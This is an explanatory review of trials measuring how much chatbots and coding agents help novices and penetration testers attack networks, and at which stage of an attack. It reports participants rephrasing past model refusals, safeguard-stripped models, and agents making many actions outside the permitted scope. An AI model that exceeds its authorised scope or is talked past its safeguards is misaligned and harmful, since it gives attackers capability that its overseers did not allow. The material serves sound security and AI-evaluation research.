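# Which stages of an attack search LLMs help human attackers with

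## The stages of an attack search and how help is measured

Adversarial search means looking for an input, action or flaw that makes a target fail, using what the searcher learns about the target along the way. The target may be a company network, a piece of software or an AI model, and the searcher may be a criminal or a tester hired by the owner. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, can explain unfamiliar software, write code and operate tools, and both attackers and testers use them. How much LLMs add to a human attacker's capability depends on which part of the search they help with.

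An attack search has three core stages. Ideation is forming a hypothesis about where or how the target might fail. Variant generation turns one idea into many concrete attempts. Iterative refinement uses the target's response to choose, correct or abandon the next attempt. Onboarding comes before these stages and provides the basic knowledge and setup needed to begin. Verification comes after them and checks whether an apparent success is real.

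A harmless example illustrates all five stages. Suppose a tester has permission to examine a program that answers general-knowledge quiz questions, and wants to know whether rewording a question without changing its meaning can make the program answer wrongly. During onboarding, the tester learns how to submit a question and what a normal answer looks like. In ideation, the tester guesses that the program loses track of negatives. In variant generation, the tester writes forty questions containing "not", each paired with a plain version that asks the same thing without it. The program gets three of the forty wrong, and all three contain two negatives. In refinement, the tester therefore drops the questions with single negatives, writes more with two, and gives up the idea if the program gets those wrong no more often than their plain versions. In verification, the tester asks the failed questions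 again, checks the answer key, and has a colleague judge whether each reworded question still means the same as its plain version, since a wrong answer doesn't count as a failure if the meaning changed.

Security testers have worked in roughly this way for decades. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, described a method in which a team lists suspected flaws, judges each one true, false or untested, and then looks for the general weakness behind the confirmed ones. He compared the first step to the part of a game-playing program that generates plausible moves, with people judging which moves are worth testing. UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) still teaches the method, and requires that a verification test be as simple as possible, succeed convincingly, and be repeatable by the tester.

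In practice the stages form a loop. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) watched 16 reverse engineers (people who work out what a program does, usually without its source code) recreate a recent piece of work. The engineers started with a broad overview, scanned the parts that looked promising, and then ran focused experiments. They formed new hypotheses from the results and went back to scanning.

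Other schemes divide an attack by how far it has progressed. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), a study of LLM systems for penetration testing, uses five phases, from discovering the target to verifying the result. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six activities, from information gathering to reporting. Phases like these do not correspond to the search stages, because a tester who has broken into one machine and wants to reach the next starts a new search, with its own ideas, variants and corrections. A finding that an LLM helps "after the first break-in" therefore does not show which of those the LLM helped with.

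Much of the evidence on human attackers comes from contests and authorised attacks. In a capture the flag contest (CTF), solving a hacking challenge reveals a secret string that proves success, so verification takes almost no effort. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, within an agreed scope, to find its weaknesses. Yu and colleagues point out that penetration testers must decide for themselves which paths are worth pursuing and whether their evidence supports a finding. Red teaming means attacking a system to learn how it fails, and in AI research the system is usually a model. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain that red-team exercises tend to end as soon as the model produces something harmful, and that the reports rarely include what the same people could have managed with a web search.

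### Three measures of uplift

Uplift is how much better people do with AI than comparable people do without it. The word implies improvement, but a treatment effect can be negative, zero or positive, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes. Some AI organisations use "uplift" for any gain in human performance, and others only for help to bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means gains from one model version to the next.

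Researchers express uplift in three ways. The percentage-point difference is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it. The ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, which Vaccaro and colleagues write as U = HAI/H, where HAI is the performance of humans with AI and H is that of humans alone. The time saving is how much less time the task takes with AI. In a trial by Yu and colleagues, 13 of 20 penetration testers with an LLM obtained a finding inside the internal network, compared with 3 of 20 without one, a difference of 50 percentage points and a ratio of 4.3.

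The measures can also rank the same results in opposite orders. The invented figures below are for groups of 100 people who try to fool the quiz program.

| Group (invented) | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio | Mean time of those who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 2 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 8 points | 5.0 | 5 hours without, 6 hours with |
| Experienced testers | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 20 points | 1.5 | 4 hours without, 3 hours with |

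Beginners gain most when help is measured as a ratio, while experienced testers gain most when it is measured as a difference. The beginners' average time can rise even if AI slowed none of them down. Suppose the two who would have succeeded anyway now take 4 hours instead of 5, and the eight new finishers take 6.5 hours each. The average rises from 5 hours to 6, though nobody is worse off, because it covers only people who finished and AI added eight slower people to that group.

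Medical guidelines for reporting trials address the first of these problems. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* warns that relative effects alone can lead readers to overstate a result when the outcome is rare, although ratios carry over better between populations with different baselines. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main guideline for randomised trials, recommends reporting both relative and absolute effects for yes-or-no outcomes.

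When nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as a flag for novel capability and want it to trigger the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, it can also happen by chance. If one in ten unassisted people could do the task, a control group of 20 would still have no successes about 12 percent of the time.

Claims that AI helps one group more than another have the same ambiguity. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes* gives an example in which a treatment raises success from 8 to 16 percent in one group and from 4 to 8 percent in another. The gain is 8 percentage points in the first group and 4 in the second, but the success rate doubles in both. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, advises researchers to specify the contrast, the population and the scale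 before fitting any model. The same advice applies to claims that AI helps with one stage more than another.

### What the comparison group may use

Attackers already have search engines, manuals, forums and ordinary software, so an LLM's help must be measured against what a person can do with those tools. Otherwise a study credits the LLM with information that a web search would have found. For example, a quiz tester without internet access cannot read what others have written about programs and negatives, so a chatbot that merely repeats it will seem more useful than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore count as uplift only the advantage an LLM gives over documents, search engines and software already available.

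Keeping a control group free of AI has become hard, partly because search engines now mix AI output into their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that some developers restrict the control group to "2023 level online resources" or similar. This gives a clean comparison, but with conditions that attackers no longer face. Control participants can also cheat, since anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot, and this raises the baseline and makes AI look less useful than it is. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, one of whom remarked that the control group in a drug trial, by contrast, probably cannot get the drug. The interviewees suggested monitoring participants, blocking sites, and offering an amnesty at the end so that participants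 can admit to cheating and researchers can exclude their data.

The baseline changes over time, even when a trial strictly enforces it. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem because, if each trial compares the newest model with what people used the year before, every step may look small while the total change is large. Participants' skill with AI also changes, and another interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI but possibly a good deal for the same person six months later. A low uplift figure can therefore mean that the model is weak, that the control group already had something similar, or that the participants did not know how to prompt it.

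### Chatbots, directed agents and agents alone

With chatbot assistance, the person asks questions and acts on the answers. An agent is an LLM that runs tools and takes successive steps itself, either under a person's direction or with only a goal. A chatbot receives the quiz program's responses only when the tester copies them over, so the tester still has to carry out each round of refinement. An agent can submit a question, read the response and write the next question, repeating this hundreds of times.

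People direct agents in many different ways. Yu and colleagues distinguish four ways for penetration testers to work with LLMs, in order of increasing autonomy: local assistance, subtask delegation, joint decision making, and goal-level delegation. In goal-level delegation, the person sets the goal, scope and constraints, and the LLM plans and executes the steps under supervision. Results from one arrangement are a poor guide to results from another. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave a lightly supervised agent the same challenges that people had earlier attempted with chatbots, and the outcomes differed greatly.

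An agent working alone has no uplift in the strict sense, since no person's performance improves, but its results are needed to interpret the other two arrangements. Vaccaro and colleagues ask every study to test humans alone, AI alone, and humans with AI, because an impressive result for humans with AI may be the model's own solution relayed through a person. They add a second ratio, synergy, which divides the performance of humans with AI by the better of humans alone and AI alone. Suppose unaided people succeed 10 percent of the time, the agent alone 60 percent, and people directing the agent also 60 percent. Uplift is 6 and synergy is 1. These people can do far more damage than before, but they contribute nothing to the search, so it makes little sense to ask which of their stages improved.

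### Why the limiting stage matters

A large gain at one stage can make a small difference overall. For example, a hypothetical 10-hour search might consist of 2 hours of ideation, 3 of variant generation and 5 of refinement. An LLM that makes variant generation ten times faster cuts those 3 hours to 18 minutes and the whole search to 7.3 hours, so the search is 10/7.3 = 1.37 times faster. A tool that only halves refinement time cuts the search to 7.5 hours, which makes it 10/7.5 = 1.33 times faster, almost the same overall gain.

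In general, if a stage takes t hours of a search that lasts T hours, and help makes that stage k times faster, the overall speed-up is T/(T − t + t/k). However large k is, the speed-up stays below T/(T − t). In this example, that limit is 10/7, or about 1.43, for variant generation and 2 for refinement.

If a search succeeds only when every stage does, its chance of success is the product of the stages' chances. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these are 0.5 for ideation, 0.8 for variant generation and 0.25 for refinement, which gives 0.10 overall. Perfecting variant generation, the strongest stage, raises the total to 0.125. Doubling the chance for either ideation or refinement raises it to 0.20. Refinement, the weakest stage, has the most room to improve, and perfecting it would raise the total to 0.40. Onboarding is also a factor in the product, so if a person cannot get started,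 the total is zero however much help they would get later.

Faster searches raise an attacker's chance of success when the attacker can try again. In these examples, an attacker with 100 hours can run ten searches, each with a 0.10 chance of success. If the searches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. Faster variant generation allows 13 searches in the same time, which raises that chance to 75 percent. Doubling the chance that refinement succeeds, without saving any time, raises it to 89 percent over the original ten searches.

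In real searches, attempts on one target are seldom independent. The stages also form a loop, so speeding up one stage can create work at the next: forty extra variants mean forty extra responses to read. The limiting stage can change too. Once variant generation takes only 18 minutes, refinement takes up 5 of the remaining 7.3 hours, and writing variants even faster would save almost no time.

### Inferring stages from whole-task results

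The main difficulty is that most studies give people AI for a whole task and score the whole task. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were randomised trials that compared people with access to an LLM against a control group. Such a trial can show that AI helped, but it can't by itself show at which stage.

A factorial trial could measure the effect of help at each stage separately. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* describes the medical version, in which four groups receive treatment A, treatment B, both or neither. In an attack search, the treatments would be help at ideation and help at refinement. The trial would also show whether the two reinforce each other, but the answer depends on whether effects are compared as differences or as ratios. In the invented search above, doubling the chance of either ideation or refinement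 alone raises the overall chance from 0.10 to 0.20, and doubling both raises it to 0.40. Measured as differences, the combined gain is 0.10 more than the sum of the separate gains. Measured as ratios, there is no interaction, since 2 times 2 is 4.

Without such a design, researchers must infer stage effects from indirect evidence, which varies in strength. The strongest comes from randomised trials that also record progress within the task. For instance, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) compared uplift on the first questions of an attack chain with uplift on later ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) argues for collecting data throughout a task to find the phase where models help most, the point where they stop helping, and the cases where they make novices perform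 worse.

Results on later questions are easy to misread because the people who reach them are no longer a random sample. Suppose 20 of 100 unassisted people pass the first question and 10 of those finish, while 60 of 100 assisted people pass it and 24 of those finish. Among people who passed the first question, the finishing rate is 50 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. AI may still have helped everyone at every step, with the later rate lower only because AI also helped weaker people pass the first question.

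Logs of assisted work show in finer detail where people used AI, but they are weaker evidence of where it helped, which only a comparison with unassisted work can show. Yu and colleagues classified 1,131 human interventions in LLM-assisted penetration tests by the activity under way, and the largest share came during the work that follows a first break-in. That could mean that the LLM was most useful there, or that it most needed correcting. Comparing task types can help identify the stage where people gained if one task gives them the flaw and another makes them find it, provided the tasks are otherwise similarly difficult. A tool's features are the weakest evidence. If a tool only suggests rewordings, any gain probably came from variant generation, although a good suggestion can also give someone a new idea.

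A study can show that AI helps at a particular stage only if it compares people with and without AI on something that stage produces, and both groups start the stage on equal terms. Results that don't meet both conditions can only suggest where AI helps.

Splitting results by stage also leaves less data for each comparison. Five stages and two skill levels make ten comparisons, and one of them may show a large effect by chance. Methodologists disagree about how strictly to guard against this. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, so they accept the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and want only lenient corrections for multiple tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the threshold at 0.005 for new causal claims. The lenient rule seems reasonable for deciding whether a model is dangerous at all, but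 the stricter one seems better for deciding which stage benefits, since an error there would lead defenders to focus on the wrong stage.

If an LLM helps with onboarding, a larger share of assisted than unassisted people should submit a first working question to the quiz program instead of giving up. Help with ideation can be measured by counting the distinct hypotheses that turn out to be right and timing how long it takes to reach the first one. Researchers can also give both groups the correct idea. If the gap between the groups then closes, ideation was its source.

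A study of variant generation has to hold the idea fixed and count how many different attempts people produce per hour and how many of them work. A large number of attempts is weak evidence by itself, because a hundred near-copies of one question amount to a single test of the quiz program. AI helps with refinement if people's attempts improve more after feedback, or if they abandon dead ends sooner. The sharpest comparison is with people who make the same number of attempts without seeing the responses. For verification, the measure is the share of claimed successes that survive an independent repeat. AI could easily lower that share by making false findings quicker to write up than to check.

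## A randomised trial of chatbots for less skilled attackers, and a retest with agents

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial by Meta of whether a chatbot makes people better at hacking. The researchers recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff who were novices in it. Each person spent an hour on a simulated attack with ordinary search engines, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. The researchers measured how many phases of the attack each person completed and how long each phase took. With the chatbot, novices completed 22 percent more phases and spent about 9 minutes 12 seconds less on each. Experts completed 6 percent fewer phases and spent 1 minute 44 seconds less on each. None of these differences was statistically significant,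 and no novice finished a whole attack in either hour. Everyone used the chatbot second, so practice may account for some of the novices' gain, though time pressure in the second hour may have made it look smaller. One expert found the model good at "evaluating potential next steps" but poor at picking specific exploits to try, which would mean it helps more with refinement than with ideation.

### The RAND trial

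The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, later commissioned a larger trial from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, which is fairly large for this field. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) give a median of 110 participants for the 16 uplift studies they discussed with researchers.

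The trial compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Both groups were stand-ins for real attackers. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers cannot recruit the malicious people they most want to study, and that the students or professionals who take their place have different motives and constraints. For example, a criminal who expects to be paid may keep trying after a setback, when a volunteer would have little reason to continue.

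Half of the participants could use AI tools and the other half could not. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Sperisen and colleagues, who later reused the challenges, participants had eight hours, and those with AI access used the models as chatbots.

The challenges were three attack chains, each a series of linked steps that make up a complete attack, with questions along the way. They covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

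The estimated uplift in completing whole chains was generally not statistically significant in either skill group. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI access was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues see this difference as a possible sign of "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies where AI helps weaker performers most, but they call the evidence limited.

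As a rough calculation, if the two skill groups were equal in size, each would have had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. With completion rates near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error on a difference between two groups of 39 is about 22 percentage points. A measured gain of 18 points would then be compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of 40 points. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it subtracts one uncertain difference from another. The gap is 13 points, and its margin of error would be about 31. Lower completion rates would narrow these margins, but not by enough to make the gap between the groups convincing.

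Novices gained more from AI than technical participants did in percentage points. They also gained more by ratio if, as one would expect, novices without AI finished less often than technical participants without AI. The choice of measure therefore matters less here than it often does. The uncertainty in the comparison comes from the number of participants.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. Because both figures cover only people who finished, they could understate the time AI saved for those who would have finished without it.

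### Onboarding and execution

AI helped novices most on the first questions of the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding uplift, meaning that AI gave them some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with execution uplift, a boost across all the tasks.

The distinction makes sense given what beginners face. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, a case study of newcomers to hacking contests, Schachner and Wachter (2026) name complex sets of tools and opaque workflows as the main barriers to entry. A novice has to learn which tools exist, how to start them and what their output means before testing a first guess about the target. Chatbots are good at explaining these things, and the explanations are much the same for every target.

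Still, AI may have helped on later questions even if the gain was largest on the first ones. The invented figures below are for four questions in sequence, where people must pass each question to reach the next. Without AI, 30 percent of those who reach a question pass it. In one version, AI doubles the pass rate on the first question and has no effect on the rest. In the other, it raises the pass rate from 30 to 40 percent on every question.

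| Question | Share of all starters who pass it, without AI | With AI help on the first question only | With equal AI help on every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Second | 9% | 18% | 16% |
| Third | 2.7% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Fourth | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

In percentage points, the gain is largest on the first question in both versions and shrinks after that because fewer people are left to benefit. The ratios differ between the versions. With help on the first question only, assisted people are twice as likely to get through each question, while with equal help throughout, the ratio grows from 1.3 on the first question to 3.2 on the fourth. But in all three columns, about one person or none in a group of 39 would be expected to finish, so a trial the size of RAND's could hardly measure the later ratios. RAND's trial is the best evidence so far on where chatbots help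 beginners, and its onboarding interpretation is plausible, but the data could also fit modest help on every question.

The speed results also do not show whether chatbots help novices carry out an attack. A novice might need 220 minutes without AI, 140 of them spent learning the tools. If a chatbot cut the learning to 20 minutes and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 100 minutes. The novice would be 2.2 times faster, the same ratio that RAND found, without any help in carrying out the attack.

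Participants in a trial like this know whether they have AI, which can also affect their motivation. Paskov and colleagues describe how people's expectations of AI can change their results. Someone with a chatbot may keep trying because help seems available, while someone in the control group may feel disadvantaged and give up early. This would distort a study of what a model knows, but in a study of attackers it is arguably part of the effect, since a criminal with a chatbot has the same expectations. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for attackers who give up less easily. To separate the two parts of onboarding, researchers could give the control group a good beginner's course and see how much of the gap remained.

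The trial is weaker evidence about ideation. Because the chain was divided into questions, participants knew roughly what to look for next, which is part of what an attacker on a real network has to work out alone. Without those questions, both help with forming hypotheses and bad advice about which one to pursue would matter more.

### What a null result can hide

When almost nobody in either group finishes, the completion rates cannot differ much, even if AI made a difference on individual steps. Researchers call this a floor effect. It is worst on tasks with many steps, because the final score counts only people who passed all of them.

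In a hypothetical six-step chain, people without AI pass each step half the time, and people with AI pass it 65 percent of the time. AI helps substantially at every step, but only 1.6 percent of people without it and 7.5 percent of people with it would finish. With 78 people in each group, that is about one finisher without AI and six with it. A standard test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.12, which most researchers would report as no significant effect. Comparing the average number of steps passed by the same people, 1.0 without AI and 1.7 with it, would typically give a p-value of about 0.005.

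A trial of laboratory work had a similar result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* compared novices who had an LLM with novices who had only the internet, 153 people in total. In the LLM group, 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6 percent of the internet group (P = 0.759). But a statistical model estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that the LLM helped people progress through the intermediate steps. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, but a reader who saw only the completion rates would have guessed that the LLM had no effect or was slightly harmful.

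A trial can also miss small chances of success that matter to defenders. If AI raised a novice's chance of finishing a hard chain from nearly zero to 2 percent, there would still be about a 21 percent chance that nobody in a group of 78 assisted people finished. Among a thousand such attackers making one attempt each, about 20 would succeed.

Even with a floor effect, the results limit how high the success rate could be. If none of 78 assisted people finish a chain, their true success rate is probably below 4 percent. Almost no one in RAND's trial finished the harder chains, which is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not make those chains easy for people with eight hours to work. The results don't show whether the chatbots brought people closer to finishing, or whether a slightly better tool would have let many of them finish. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future studies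 focus on bottleneck tasks, where a small amount of extra help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks.

A trial also tests only the attacks its designers chose. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one path does not rule out uplift on paths nobody studied. Another, who was working on a cybersecurity study, worried that the lab environments might not be realistic enough for the results to matter. Trial participants usually can't switch to an easier target when they get stuck, as a real attacker can.

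### Refusals

Half of the RAND participants with AI access (about 39 people) met refusals from the model. Of those, 40 percent (about 16 people, or a fifth of everyone with AI access) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say this made participants less efficient.

The uplift figures therefore apply to models with their safeguards in place, which is what someone with an ordinary chatbot account would use. They may understate what the same person could do with a model that never refuses, such as an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) whose safeguards someone has removed. Meta's trial is closer to that case, because Wan and colleagues tested Llama 3 without the separate filter they recommend for blocking requests about attacks. They found no significant uplift, but the model was older and participants had only an hour for each attack.

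Refusals could also help explain why novices gained most on the first questions. A request for help breaking into a machine looks more suspicious than a question about what a common tool does. If the models refused more often as the chains went on, they would have seemed more useful for onboarding than for execution even if they were equally capable of both. Safeguards would then account for part of the weak uplift on execution, and removing them would increase that uplift. Comparing the number of refusals on each question with the uplift on that question would be a fairly easy way to check.

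How much refusals hinder people seems to depend on the task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices either LLMs or only the internet for eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The novices with LLMs consistently did better, and Scale Labs, one of the organisations behind the study, reports that refusals did not appear to keep participants from most of the relevant information. A person who wants a fact can rephrase the question or ask another model and lose only a few minutes, but someone in the middle of an attack may need many answers in a row, and each refusal interrupts the work.

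Safeguards can also change during a trial. A researcher planning a three-month cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun to refuse more often after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. RAND's trial ran for about five months. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between the groups remains fair, but the result averages over different versions of the model. If participants take part at different times, earlier ones may get a more helpful assistant than later ones.

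### The same challenges with an agent

In a retest that RAND published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from the human trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and usage fees totalled less than $20. The researchers used straightforward prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. They intervened only a little, mostly to deal with processes that had hung.

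Within months, attack chains that had defeated nearly everyone in the human trial became quick and cheap to complete. The retest used newer models and let them act for themselves instead of giving advice. It doesn't show which change mattered more. Finding out would require running the 2025 models as agents or giving people the 2026 models as chatbots. I suspect both changes mattered, but no measurement shows how much each contributed.

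In the retest, the agent took over execution, variant generation and most of the refinement from the person. An attacker who works this way no longer needs to understand why an attempt failed. Sperisen and colleagues give the example of "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who once depended on malicious programs that skilled programmers had written in advance. An agent can now write and run such a program on demand.

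An attacker with an agent can also refine an attack mainly by spending money, whereas one with a chatbot has to spend hours of attention on extra attempts. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attacked two simulated networks, one of which required 32 steps. Each doubling of the computing power spent on an attempt added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau.

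The only stage left to the attacker is a reduced form of onboarding, which means installing the agent, getting it running and pointing it at a target. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people may find the installation daunting, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help with it. If chatbots help novices most with the first steps, as the human trial suggests, a novice could use a chatbot to get started and an agent to do the rest.

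In an unplanned finding from the retest, one model used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. A half-repaired system may therefore be easier to attack than an untouched one. Leftovers from an earlier run can also make an agent look faster and cheaper than it is when researchers test it.

### What the retest did not measure

No novices took part in the retest. RAND's researchers ran the agent, and although they kept hacking knowledge out of their prompts, they knew what the challenges were and could recognise a hung process. A novice might wait an hour without noticing that anything was wrong, or might stop the agent just before it succeeded. The claim that novices can now carry out these attacks is inferred from how little the researchers had to do. That inference is strong for contest challenges, where a secret string confirms success,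 but weaker for real targets, where the attacker has to judge whether the agent's report is true.

The biology trial is a reason for some caution here. LLMs had scored well on biology benchmarks, yet the novices who used them still rarely completed the laboratory work. But those novices had to do the work by hand, while a hacking agent acts on the target directly, so less can go wrong between the model's ability and the result.

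The targets were also passive, with known kinds of weakness and nobody watching for intruders or trying to remove them. Sperisen and colleagues stress this limitation and add that AI may also be strengthening defenders, which a test of attack alone does not measure. AISI says its cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which it tests models, have similarly lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. Defenders matter particularly for refinement, because an attacker who fails on a passive target loses almost nothing and learns something from the attempt, while a failure on a watched network may end the attack.

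RAND predicted that tests on passive systems would soon be too easy for agents. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that, by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The model scored 52 percent for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent.

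Much of the newer research measures agents working alone. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), for example, tests agents on attacking and repairing software, and defines "help" as autonomous performance rather than any improvement in what people can do. Such tests show what an attacker could hand over to an agent, but not how often a novice would manage to do so, or whether a skilled person would get further with the agent than the agent gets alone. Yu and colleagues ran a randomised trial of people using an agent, published in November 2026, but their participants were penetration testers.

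## Penetration testers with and without an LLM

RAND's retest showed how far an agent could get with almost no direction, but it included no one who might have directed the agent better. Yu and colleagues partly filled that gap with a trial comparing experienced penetration testers working without AI, similar testers directing an agent, and the same agent working alone.

The 40 participants ranged from people with some practical project experience to veterans of real-world attack exercises, and 26 were in the top two of four experience levels. The researchers paired people of similar experience, then randomly gave one member of each pair access to an LLM. Everyone had eight hours to attack their own copy of the same simulated company network, knowing only its entry address and which targets they had permission to attack. Testers could reach the network's outer zone from outside, but had to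 break into it and work inwards to reach the three internal networks.

Assisted testers could use only one AI tool, a general-purpose coding agent running one model. Yu and colleagues chose this agent and model partly because they seldom refused authorised work, so refusals probably affected these results less than RAND's. The model cost roughly $7.50 per tester, about 5 percent of the 1,000-yuan fee each was paid. The researchers recorded every screen, so cheating in the control group should have been fairly easy to spot.

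### How the researchers scored the tests

An open-ended test has no secret string to confirm success, so the researchers had to decide what counted. They split each report into separate findings, removed repeats, and checked each claim against evidence of what the tester had done. A finding counted only if the tester had demonstrated it and it added something new. For example, a tester who already had access to a database got no credit for copying more data out of it. Two experts then graded the severity of the remaining 128 findings. They agreed on 115 and settled the rest with a third expert.

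A Critical finding, the complete takeover of a target or its main function, earned 8 points. A High finding, serious unauthorised access short of a takeover, earned 5. Medium findings earned 3, Low findings 2, and informational ones 1. A tester who took over one machine and found two Medium flaws would score 8 + 3 + 3 = 14.

The score does not depend on where in the network a finding lies, so eight pieces of information from the outer zone are worth as much as taking over a machine deep inside. Yu and colleagues therefore also counted the targets on which each tester found something, and noted which testers found anything on the internal networks.

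### Results with and without the LLM

| Measure | Without LLM (20 testers) | With LLM (20 testers) | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
| Mean number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Points per finding | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Actions outside the permitted scope | 8 | 505 | 73 |

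In 18 of the 20 pairs, the assisted tester had both the higher score and more findings, which would almost never happen by chance. The means understate the gap between typical testers because one unassisted tester scored 158, the highest score in the trial and nearly 30 percent of the unassisted group's points. The best assisted tester scored 135. The median score of assisted testers was more than four times that of unassisted testers.

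Testers with an LLM averaged 9.4 High or Critical findings, compared with 4.1 for testers without one. This difference accounts for 78 percent of the gap in mean scores. The proportional increase was larger for less severe findings, which averaged 5.9 per person with an LLM and 1.5 without, so assisted testers scored fewer points per finding.

With 20 people in each group, the 50-point gain in reaching the internal network has a margin of error of about 26 points either way, so its size is uncertain but it is very unlikely to be zero. This result is much clearer than the generally insignificant uplift that Aguirre and colleagues found for less skilled people with chatbots, though the two trials differ in participants, tools and scoring.

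Assisted testers found something on 5.70 targets on average, against 2.55 for unassisted testers, almost entirely because more of them got inside. Testers who stayed outside averaged 1.86 targets with the LLM and 1.59 without it. Those who got inside averaged 7.77 with it and 8.00 without it. If 65 percent of unassisted testers had got inside, as in the assisted group, and the averages for those inside and outside had stayed the same, the unassisted mean would have been 0.65 × 8.00 + 0.35 × 1.59 = 5.76, slightly above the assisted figure.

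So the bottleneck in this network seems to have been getting in, and the LLM made the difference there. It may also have helped after that. The three unassisted testers who got in were probably among the best in their group, while the 13 assisted ones probably included weaker testers who got in only with the LLM's help. These weaker testers may have needed more help to do as well as the strongest from there.

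### What the agent did alone

With the same time and permissions, the agent alone scored higher than the average assisted tester and higher than at least half of the assisted testers. But all 22 of its findings were in the outer zone.

Assisted testers had a mean score of 65.95, compared with 26.75 for unassisted testers, an uplift of 2.5. Synergy was only 0.87 because the agent scored 76 alone, so testers would have scored higher on average by letting it work without them. This is probably partly because testers spent time looking for a way inside, while the agent alone used that time to collect more flaws in the outer zone. When a person was directing it, the agent also sometimes paused for an answer and may have sat idle until one came.

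The order is reversed for reaching the internal network. Assisted testers got in 65 percent of the time, unassisted testers 15 percent, and the agent alone never did. This suggests that the model adds volume while the person chooses where to direct it. On its own, the agent kept working on one target in the outer zone. When a tester's agent stalled on that same target, the tester sent it to a different one, and from there it got inside.

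The list of findings supports this reading. The two groups of testers together produced 120 of the 128 distinct findings, and only the unattended agent found the other 8. Those 8 were more than a third of the agent's findings, as one would expect if it thoroughly searched areas that people had left for more promising ones.

Other studies of agents have found similar results. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed runs by five LLM systems. They attributed 42 percent of the failures to missing tools or knowledge and 58 percent to poor planning or losing track of what the system had already learned. In 16 percent of the failures, the system had committed to one path too early. On a network of several machines, where attacks took five to ten steps, planning and memory problems accounted for 79 percent of failures.

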